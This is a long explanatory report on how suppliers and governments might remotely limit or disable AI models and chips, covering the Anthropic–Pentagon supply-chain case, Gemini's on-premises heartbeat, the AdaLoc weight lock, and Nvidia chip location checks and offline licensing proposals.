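The lawyers are therefore right about the definition, but they probably overstate how often the government will use it this way. The Pentagon buys a lot of software that somebody could suspend, and it cannot designate every supplier. The definition is more likely to affect negotiations, because an official who dislikes a suspension clause or a usage policy can now ask the supplier to delete it, and both sides will know what happened to Anthropic. Henderson foresaw this when she warned that the government could designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked,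 even lawful ones applied in good faith.

A supplier could try to protect itself by handing over a static copy and giving up all remote control. That would remove most of the problem for conventional software, but it might not for an AI model, because the majority treated the training itself as manipulation. Every commercial model has had some training of this kind. The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI reportedly included a "safety layer", which would also seem to meet the majority's definition of manipulation if it blocks anything. OpenAI's situation differs from Anthropic's because the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's limits.

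### The ban in force, and the request for a rehearing

The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department. The Associated Press notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement despite Anthropic's win in California, because that case concerned a different statute.

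Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It has also hurt contractors that had no part in the dispute. Trade associations told the California court that the government's actions had led to terminated contracts and disrupted work, and that some companies would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. The ban's scope is also uncertain. The rule covers products used "as part of the performance of" a federal contract, and the lawyers in the National Law Review ask whether that includes a human resources tool that runs on Claude. They expect some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely to avoid the question.

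On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Its central argument, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, is that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic also argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's requirements for notice and a response, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation.

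A week later Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, joined former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians in supporting the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept if the contractors' lawyers are right about what the ruling means, though the government could answer that it used the power against Anthropic in unusual circumstances and that the wider fears are speculative.

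Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026) thinks one is likely here. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favouring the executive branch. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November. Until it does, contractors must keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, and the Pentagon can exclude a supplier for limits that the supplier disclosed in advance and could not enforce remotely.

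## Gemini on customers' own servers

Google supplies Gemini models that run on customers' premises. One version shuts down if it loses contact with Google for half an hour, whereas Anthropic had no way to stop Claude once it was running on US military networks. Another version of Gemini has no internet connection, so Google has to rely on tamper protection, people on site and the contract instead.

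Both versions belong to Google Distributed Cloud, which puts Google's cloud software on machines in the customer's building. It appeals to banks, government agencies and others that cannot let their data leave. Google calls the versions "connected" and "air-gapped". An air-gapped network has no link to the outside.

### The thirty-minute heartbeat

A customer of the connected version buys and maintains a Dell server with eight Nvidia chips, built to an exact specification. Google supplies and manages the software and sends a technician to install it, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The model runs inside a confidential virtual machine, a software computer within the server. The processor keeps the virtual machine's memory encrypted, so even the server's owner should not be able to read it.

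Google Cloud's *How it works* describes a "heartbeat" between the server and Google. The server uses it to keep proving that the protected software is intact. The heartbeat needs an uninterrupted internet connection, and if it stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it returns.

Gemini's half-hour limit without a connection is much shorter than the seven days that Google allows ordinary programs on its connected hardware. A bank with a cut cable might keep its other software running for a week but lose Gemini after half an hour. Microsoft's document-reading containers also last longer than Gemini does.

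Google presents the heartbeat as a security measure. It does not say whether it would withhold the heartbeat from a customer that stopped paying or broke the usage policy. It presumably could, because under the firewall settings in Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*, the attestation traffic, model downloads and management traffic all go to Google. Google may have other ways to stop the model. Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints* explains that customers load and unload models with Google Cloud commands, so a customer locked out of its Google account would probably struggle to load the model again.

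The customer also has to subscribe to a certificate service from Intel, which makes the server's main processors. The customer has to give Google the access keys for that service and let the server reach a separate address for Intel attestation. A long fault at Intel could presumably stop Gemini even if the customer and Google had done nothing wrong.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

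Google does not explain in these documents where it keeps the key that decrypts Gemini's weights, or when the server receives it. What it does describe fits a general design that any supplier could use:

1. The supplier encrypts the weights and ships the encrypted file. Someone who steals the disk or copies the file gets only scrambled numbers. The supplier has to keep the decryption key secret, and has to trust its own staff to do so.

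2. The customer's server starts the supplier's software in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. Encrypting the disk is not enough, because a chip can only calculate with decrypted weights. elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, points out that the operating system and the cloud provider's administrative tools can normally read a machine's working memory. The sealed area shuts them out, provided that the chip makers built it properly.

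3. The processor takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret built into the chip. This signed proof is an attestation. The supplier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of its own release, which exposes a customer who has altered the software to save the decrypted weights. The supplier has to trust the chip maker here, since Intel provides both the certificates behind these signatures and the lists of revoked ones.

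4. The supplier sends the decryption key in a form that only the attested environment can open, and the environment decrypts the weights inside its sealed memory. The key crosses the customer's network without the customer being able to read it. The supplier now depends on its own programmers, because a bug in the software could leak the key or the weights.

5. The permission to run expires after a set time, and the software has to attest again to renew it. Renewal guards against a customer who was honest at installation and later changes. It needs a clock that the customer cannot turn back, or a seven-day licence could stay on its sixth day forever.

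6. To withdraw the model, the supplier refuses to renew. The software erases the key and the decrypted weights from memory and stops. The customer still has the encrypted file but cannot use it.

Refusing to send a new key does not remove the one already in the server's memory, so the software must erase that key itself. A supplier that checked permission only when the server started could not cut off a customer who never restarted it. Some proposals would put the renewal check in the AI chip instead of the software.

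Most of the calculation happens on the graphics chips, so the seal has to cover those as well as the main processor. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Google's platform supports this protection on both. Nvidia says the protection serves both parties, preventing outsiders from viewing or changing the customer's prompts and guarding the model's owner against unauthorised access or tampering. Customers can also use attestation themselves, as in another Google product that lets their program check the server's attestation before it sends any prompts.

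The design's main weakness is that the customer physically controls the server. A bank or an intelligence agency can open the case in a locked room and attack the chips for as long as the software keeps running. The heartbeat is probably meant more to limit such attacks than to enforce payment. If the owner disconnects the server to work on it unobserved, the decrypted weights should stay in memory for only about another half hour.

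### The version with no connection

A heartbeat is impossible on an air-gapped network. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains that even to install the software, someone has to download it on a connected computer, bring it in on a portable drive, and use a checksum (a short code calculated from the file) to confirm that nothing changed on the way.

Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, announced in April 2026 that it would offer Gemini on a single disconnected server. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026) that the model sits only in volatile memory, which empties when the power goes off. If somebody tampers with the protected environment, the machine records the violation, turns off and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

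This time bomb reacts to tampering, though, and Driggers did not describe a timer that would stop the model when a contract ended. Driggers also did not explain how a disconnected customer gets the model back after a power cut. If that takes a visit or a connection to Google, the supplier could withhold the model after any power cut. The customer's licence would then, in effect, have an unknown end date, which better backup batteries could delay.

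A new version of Gemini can arrive over a brief private connection to Google. For customers who never allow one, Cirrascale unplugs and purges the old server and delivers another with the new model on it. The swap also gives Cirrascale an obvious opportunity to stop serving a customer, since it can take away the old server without bringing a new one. Until then, Cirrascale can do little remotely to cut off a customer who keeps the server running.

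It is less clear who holds the keys that encrypt Gemini's weights. Google Cloud's *Encryption at rest* describes encryption keys for stored data that are protected by a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for guarding keys, and the customer manages some of them. These are probably not the keys to Gemini's weights, because a supplier that wanted to keep the weights from the customer would be unlikely to let the customer manage the key.

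### What Google's contract requires

Google's contract for the air-gapped platform explains the customer's duties much more clearly than how Google would enforce them. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require a customer whose subscription ends to stop using the software and delete all copies. A separate clause requires the customer to delete Google's models from the hardware and every other system it can reach. While the contract lasts, the customer must restrict access to the models, keep access logs, lock the room and report any breach promptly.

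Google may suspend the use of its models immediately if the customer breaches those security duties, or if Google suspects that the customer is trying to extract a model's components. But the terms do not describe any technical means of disabling an air-gapped model remotely, or any licence that expires automatically.

Google offers its generative models on the air-gapped platform only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution", in which the customer gets no licence to the model and may not download any part of it. People working for Google therefore presumably administer the system and could unload the model on site. They would need a pass to the building, however, which a defence ministry in dispute with Google could cancel.

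The operators probably also handle updates to Gemini. Customers who run the rest of the platform themselves must install each new release within 30 days of being notified, and Google disclaims liability for harm caused by failing to do so. The clause doesn't give Google a way to install the update on a disconnected machine, so a customer could leave a known fault in place for a year and only be in breach of contract.

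The terms also ban clinical use of Google's generative services. The hospital in the earlier example would not have been allowed to use Gemini to look for bleeds in brain scans, however long its licence. Google has no outside connection to the servers that would let it detect a hospital breaking this rule.

### Removing the model's strongest weights

Everything described so far protects ordinary model weights, so a decrypted copy that escaped from the sealed environment would work for anyone, indefinitely. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second defence, in which the distributed model is useless until someone puts back a small part of it.

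Their method, AdaLoc, adds up the absolute sizes of the weights in each neuron (or each filter, in a network that processes images). Within each layer, it selects the 5% with the highest totals, sets their weights to zero, and leaves the other weights unchanged. The positions and original values of the zeroed weights form the "key", which is not cryptographic. Writing the original values back unlocks the model.

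Mathematics gives some support for the choice. The largest 5% of a layer's weights account for at least 5% of the layer's variance, so removing them multiplies the variance by at most 0.95. Over *L* layers, the main term in the upper bound on the output's variance is multiplied by at most 0.95 to the power *L*. That is about 0.0004 for a 152-layer network but 0.54 for a 12-layer network, which is too small a reduction to make a model useless. In practice the largest weights account for much more than their minimum share of the variance. The case for AdaLoc therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

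Earlier locks of this kind broke when the owner fine-tuned the model, or trained it further for a new job, because the changes spread through all the weights. AdaLoc limits fine-tuning to the weights in the key, so the owner can update a customer's model by sending a new key.

Wang and colleagues tested this with ResNet-152, an image-recognition network. They made the key using a set of handwritten digits, then retrained the model on three harder sets of pictures. They also simulated an attacker who had the locked model and up to a fifth of the relevant data and tried to repair the model by fine-tuning it.

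| Pictures | Random guessing | With the key | Without the key | After the attack (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 classes) | 10% | 92.60% | 10.01% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10% | 91.26% | 10.00% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1% | 88.88% | 1.02% | 6.1% |

After the same retraining, three older locks had practically stopped working, since the model was still 76% to 93% accurate without a key. AdaLoc also locked BERT, a language model used here to sort news stories into four topics. This cut BERT's accuracy from 87.2% to 25.3%, about the same as guessing.

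Paying customers lose a little performance. Training only the key weights worked about as well as training the whole model on most tasks, and sometimes better. The exception was TweetEval, a tweet sentiment test, where DeBERTa scored 66.2% with only the key weights trained and 74.5% with the whole model trained.

The attack results look too favorable to the lock. The attacker reached only 28.3% accuracy using a fifth of Fashion-MNIST, but a simple classifier trained from scratch on those 12,000 small pictures should get well over 70% right. The repair attempt in the test was probably much weaker than what a determined customer could manage. Wang and colleagues did not test other attacks, such as distillation, and relied instead on the analysis of an earlier lock.

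### How far this carries over to large language models

These experiments tested only classifiers, not models that generate text as Gemini does. Wang and colleagues leave large language models to future work and warn that ability may be more spread out in generative models, which could make the key less stable.

The lock would probably work on Gemini too, since removing the strongest 5% of neurons from every layer should wreck almost any network. Whether it would resist repair is less certain. The attacker in the experiments had a limited supply of suitable pictures, but text is plentiful, and a customer could also train the locked model to imitate an open-weight one. The customer would already have about 95% of an extremely expensive set of weights, which might make repair much cheaper than training a new model, but the picture experiments can't show whether it would.

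The key's size is another difficulty. For a model with 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each, a key made of 5% of the weights would take up about 10 gigabytes. The small sealed environments that Wang and colleagues discuss have around 10 megabytes of secure memory. Servers like Google's have far larger sealed environments, but those can hold the entire model, so there is less reason to split it.

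For remote shutdown, the bigger problem is that AdaLoc's key does not expire. A customer who reads it once can use it forever, so Wang and colleagues keep it in a trusted execution environment and list revocation as an unsolved problem. Even with AdaLoc, a supplier would need attestation and renewal. AdaLoc would mainly help if a locked copy leaked from a customer's disk, and encrypting the file already deals with most of that risk.

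### Licences of one, seven and thirty days

A supplier that uses an expiring licence must choose how long it lasts. For example, a bank might run a model on its own servers to summarise loan applications, with software that renews its licence every midnight.

| Licence | Longest a withdrawn customer keeps running | Longest outage survived, if it starts just after a renewal | Longest outage survived, if it starts just before one |
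|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | None |
| 7 days | 7 days | 7 days | 6 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 29 days |

As in the hospital example, the second and third columns are the same because both customers are living on their last renewal.

If the bank's one-day licence is renewed only at midnight, a five-minute connection failure at that moment means the old licence expires before the new one arrives, and the bank loses its model. If the supplier issued a new one-day licence every hour, the bank could keep using the model through an outage of at least 23 hours, and a customer whose licence the supplier stopped renewing would still lose the model within a day. Frequent renewal costs the supplier almost nothing, so it makes sense whatever the length of the licence.

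The right licence length depends on how common outages and withdrawals are. Suppose the supplier has 200 customers, all renewing hourly. In an average year, 20 of them lose their connection for more than a day, two for more than a week and none for more than a month, and the supplier withdraws the model from one customer.

With one-day licences, the supplier would cut off about 20 honest customers a year to stop the customer whose licence was withdrawn up to six days sooner than with seven-day licences. That seems hard to justify if the customer has merely failed to pay. Thirty-day licences would spare two more honest customers than seven-day ones, but the withdrawn customer could keep running the model for up to 23 days longer. Seven days looks about right on these invented figures. If the supplier feared that a customer was using the model to break into other companies' networks, even one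 day would be too long, and the supplier might reasonably accept the 20 interruptions.

Someone would have to carry each licence renewal into an air-gapped site. That would mean 365 deliveries a year for a one-day licence, 52 for a seven-day licence, and about 12 for a thirty-day licence. Only the thirty-day licence seems practical for most of these sites, perhaps with the renewal on the same drive as a monthly software update. A military base or a bank vault would therefore probably get the longest licence, although a supplier would also find it hardest to stop the model there in any other way.

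Google's half-hour limit is far shorter than any of these. On the invented figures, it would interrupt service for at least the same 20 customers every year, plus everyone whose connection failed for an afternoon. The limit makes commercial sense only if Google fears the theft of Gemini's weights much more than it fears annoying its customers. A bank that could not accept such interruptions might buy the air-gapped version instead, which Google would have to send someone to shut down in person.

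## Nvidia's AI chips and the dispute over remote disabling

Google can stop Gemini on a customer's server because Google's own software runs there. Disabling an Nvidia chip remotely would stop whatever its owner was running on it. Nvidia says its chips have no feature that allows this. In 2025 the Chinese government suspected that they did, while a member of the US Congress wanted to add one so that smuggled chips would be useless in China. Congress is now close to requiring location checks on exported chips, but not a way to turn them off.

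### A bill to find smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers profit from evading the rules. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual route, in which a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. The Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China within three months. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, has far too few resources to track every shipment.

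In May 2025 Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he was planning a bill to make regulators write rules for tracking chips after sale. The bill would also prevent a chip from booting if it was not properly licensed under export controls. Foster said that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the tracking technology, and independent experts agreed.

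The Chip Security Act, which Foster and seven other House members introduced on 15 May, took up the first part. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would require chip makers to build location-verification technology into chips before exporting them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version. According to the findings in *Chip Security Act* (2025), the draft from Rep. Huizenga's office, the United States could relax its controls and send partner countries larger shipments with less delay if the technology helps to catch smugglers. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location checks.

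### The H20 and Nvidia's denial

Washington had just allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China when China's internet regulator summoned the company on 31 July 2025 over fears that the chips "can be tracked and turned off remotely", according to AP News' *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* (2025). The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Windows Central traces the concern at least partly to American officials' talk of adding trackers to exported hardware.

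Nvidia replied within days, in English and Chinese. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'*. Reber was answering Beijing with "do not" and Washington with "should not". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the post also urged American policymakers to drop proposals for hardware features that would track or disable chips.

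Outsiders cannot easily check Nvidia's denial, but the company had good commercial reasons not to hide a switch whose discovery would drive away every foreign customer. Its chips contain some parts that a disabling system would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a study of twenty possible controls on AI hardware, describes secret keys that Nvidia fuses into each H100 chip at the factory and a startup check that accepts only signed firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip). Nvidia could presumably write firmware that required a licence, but a wary owner could keep running the old version.

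### How a timed reply can show where a chip is

In December 2025, four months after the denial, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it would work against smuggling.

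The best-known way to check a chip's location without trusting its owner relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a private key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the landmark times the reply.

Suppose an exporter has told the Commerce Department that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark there gets a signed reply from the chip in 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 1,200 kilometres in that time, and the message had to go there and back, so the chip can be at most about 600 kilometres away. It could be in Singapore but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. Using several landmarks can narrow the area further.

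A slow reply is much harder to interpret, because the chip may be in China or somebody may be downloading a large file on the same line. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden country when the measurements cannot rule it out. That seems acceptable if the next step is a phone call or an inspection, but it would be reckless to disable the chip on that basis. The same paper lists false alarms among its unsolved problems.

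Owners may also be able to make a distant chip look closer than it is by using a private fibre line, which carries messages faster than the ordinary internet. This works if the regulator estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but a strict speed-of-light limit prevents it. The limit does not help if the owner extracts a chip's private key and loads it onto another machine that stays behind in Malaysia to answer the messages. A data centre with no outside connection cannot answer, so somebody would have to inspect it.

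### The bill, the export rules and the inquiries by December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). This version lets the Commerce Department choose the checking method. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers among the possible methods. The budget office expects the work to require ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people could not visit many of the world's data centres, so exporters would presumably do most of the checking.

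The revision also gave the industry more time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two versions and quotes the clauses at length, though Rehman supports the bill and admits to having no legal experience. Commerce would have a year to require a first security mechanism, up from 180 days, and two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms, up from one. It would then have up to two more years in which it "may" require the enhanced mechanisms, a change from "shall" in the first version. Enhanced mechanisms might therefore be four years away. Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which could give a smuggler time to prepare.

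The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill that March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster contradicted this in November, telling MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the same requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the account. Foster is not neutral, since he cosponsored the bill, but his account is easy to believe because Nvidia already sells software that shows what country a chip is in.

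By then the bill had also gained support from a controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. US authorities are criminally investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, Infobae reports. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate. The New York Times reported that the inquiry had moved from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November.

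In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By October 2026 Nvidia maintained that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify chips' identities and locations for Commerce Department audits and covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about as many as a single leading developer might use to train its models. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalty for customers who do not comply. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell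 them more chips.

The export rules have changed repeatedly. By January 2026 the Trump administration had agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, with 25% going to the US government, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By November Nvidia had stopped these sales. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to China-based companies. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that an operator may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already owns. So Commerce has claimed authority over some installed chips but has no technical means of stopping them.

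The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate's version of that bill included the act and two related bills, while the House's had no comparable provisions, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). One of the related bills would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the other would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Trump administration had offered technical comments but no endorsement. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, agreed on 3 December to include all three, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

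Even then, the government could learn that a chip was in China but could not turn it off. Foster plans to return in 2027 to the second half of his original idea, with a bill that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before it comes into use.

### Offline licensing

The most detailed proposals for disabling chips use an expiring licence, because an owner could block a stop signal. The method is called offline licensing because the chip never has to contact anyone. The owner can download the licence on another computer and bring it to the chip on a drive. Offline licensing could therefore work in a military data centre with no outside network connection, where Google's half-hourly heartbeat could not.

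The licence is a short file that permits a set amount of computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* explains how each item in it blocks a particular way of cheating:

- A digital signature stops the owner from forging a licence. The issuer signs the file with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key in memory that the owner cannot alter.
- A device number stops the owner from using one licence on a thousand chips.
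- A licence number that rises with each renewal stops the owner from loading the same licence twice, because the chip rejects old numbers.

A counter on the chip then subtracts what the owner uses. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it gets a new licence. In one version, which Ansari attributes to researchers at RAND, a policy institute, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already uses the same basic idea commercially, selling some server processors with features that stay locked until the customer pays for a licence.

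The counter could record arithmetic operations, energy use, data moving in and out of memory, or clock cycles, the regular ticks that drive a chip's circuits. James Petrie, who proposed the embedded off-switch mentioned at the start, favours clock cycles because they are easy to count and fairly hard to fake. But a clock can tick just as fast while the chip waits for data as while it calculates, so an owner who kept the chip busier would get more computation from the same licence.

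An attacker might tamper with the counter, bypass the part that slows the chip, or disrupt the mechanism by cutting the power at a chosen moment. To counter this, Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling some logic the chip needs. Ansari reports that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single tamper-proof case protects them.

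### What a month's allowance buys

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of an H100 in a common number format, and its owner keeps it 40% busy. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so a 30-day allowance is

10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^21 operations.

One month's licences for a cluster of 10,000 chips would allow 1.04 × 10^25 operations. That is just enough to train a model past the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

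If the issuer refuses to renew, the cluster can still use its remaining operations, which come to about 3.5 × 10^24 on the twentieth day. If the refusal comes the day after a renewal, nearly the whole allowance is left, and the owner could finish a training run that the issuer was trying to prevent.

This allowance also differs from the hospital's seven-day licence because it runs out with use, not on a fixed date. An owner who ran the chips at 80% instead of 40% would use up the month's allowance in 15 days. An owner who expected a refusal could cut back to 10% and make a full allowance last 120 days, or switch off half the chips and save their allowances for later. To set a final date as well, the issuer would need a clock on the chip that the owner could not turn back.

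Smaller licences reduce the remainder. A one-day allowance is about 3.5 × 10^19 operations per chip, or 3.5 × 10^23 for the cluster, far too little to train a very large model. The issuer would then have to sign 10,000 licences a day for this one customer. A computer could easily do that, but if the issuer's system failed for a day, every customer's chips would stop at once. Nobody has yet shown how to manage licences reliably across hundreds of thousands of chips.

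Under the 1% fallback, the cluster would have the computing power of about 100 ordinary chips. That might keep a hospital's scan reader working, but a training run of 10^25 operations would take nearly eight years. Slowing a chip instead of stopping it would therefore protect some customers from a mistaken refusal without much helping someone train a large model.

### A second processor in a sealed case

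Petrie and colleagues have a more ambitious proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. They would put the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second, general-purpose computer called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could enforce more complicated rules than a simple allowance. It could permit small jobs without a licence but require one for a very large training run, or require a safety test during training. It could also encrypt a model so that only certain other chips could run it.

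An owner could use the guarantee processor only to prove facts to someone else, without having it enforce anything. For example, the owner could prove that a model's training stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the model or the data.

Sensors in the case would erase the secret keys if they detected drilling or other interference, including the key that the chip uses to sign its reports. The chip could still calculate, but nobody would have reason to believe its reports. A harsher setting would also blow many microscopic fuses and permanently destroy the AI chip. The designers keep the sensors and fuses separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody, including a hacker, can use them to destroy a country's chips over the internet. A faulty sensor could presumably still ruin an expensive chip.

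Remote control would instead come through firmware updates. The guarantee processor could block the chip unless it received new firmware at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. Petrie and colleagues include this rule to keep security fixes up to date, but it would also act as an expiring licence, because whoever approves the updates could stop a chip by withholding one.

### Sharing the power to refuse

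Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. If several governments had to sign each renewal, whether one of them could disable a chip by refusing to sign would depend on how many signatures the chip required.

Suppose five governments can sign.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the chip |
|---|---|
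| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 |

If all five governments must sign to keep a chip running, any one of them can stop it by refusing. If a simple majority is enough, three must refuse before the chip stops. If one signature is enough, any government can keep a chip running on its own, even a dangerous one. A majority rule seems the most sensible of these, though three close allies among the five could still act together.

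Someone would also have to decide who the five are and what happens if one doesn't answer in time. Ansari found proposals for shared control of disabling but no detailed designs.

### What engineers could build now

Ansari rated each mechanism from published research. Where sources disagreed, the study took the more cautious view.

| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Can be used now |
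| Software location checks that time a reply | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Location hardware with strong tamper resistance | Needs research and development |
| Counter on the chip that resists its owner | Needs research and development |
| Off-switch built into the chip | Needs research and development |
| Joint cryptographic control of training runs | Speculative |

The location checks are nearly ready because the H100 can already prove its identity, and people have demonstrated the method on it. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, costing less than $1 million over several years. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, reportedly concluded in September 2026 that signals from the chip were the cheapest option in the Chip Security Act. The industry's description, "potentially infeasible", therefore seems exaggerated,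 at least for software that only has to catch ordinary smugglers.

Disabling is much further off. The H100 has counters for operations and data transfers, but engineers built them for finding faults, and firmware can access them. They might work with a cooperative cloud company but not with an owner who wanted to cheat. A stronger design would need new circuits. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop these, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years later. If the firms had started in April 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and spring 2034. Older chips would still have no off-switch, and smugglers would presumably prefer them.

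*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, which grew out of an August 2024 workshop of security and AI researchers, likewise calls research on licensing AI hardware "nascent". Advocates largely accept this. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for offline licensing as part of a worldwide "pause button" for dangerous training runs, but acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready to deploy.

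### Whether a disabling feature would help hackers

Reber objected that backdoors and kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He argued that companies are supposed to find and fix weaknesses in their products, and that a disabling feature is a deliberate weakness. Nvidia compared such a feature to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US encryption device that would have let the government decrypt private calls. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), Nvidia said the Clipper Chip had let malicious parties tamper with the software and had undermined confidence in American devices.

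A strong argument against a stop signal is that a thief who stole the key that signs stop messages could shut down chips all over the world in minutes. With offline licensing, a thief who stole the licence key could make unlimited licences, which would ruin the scheme but would not turn off anyone's chips. To harm honest customers, an attacker would have to keep new licences from reaching them until their allowances ran out. With 30-day allowances, the customers would probably have time to find another way to get licences.

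A mistake in the chip itself would be more serious. If the licence check wrongly rejected valid licences, a software update might not fix it, and replacing the hardware in every affected data centre could take years. Nvidia is also right that the feature would concentrate a lot of power in the issuer. An attacker who got inside the issuer's office, or a government that gave it an order, could make it refuse licences to everyone at once.

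The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker on privacy, because the chip was designed to make private messages readable, whereas a licence check does not require access to the customer's data. The comparison is also a weak argument against location checks alone, which Nvidia now requires from some of its own customers.

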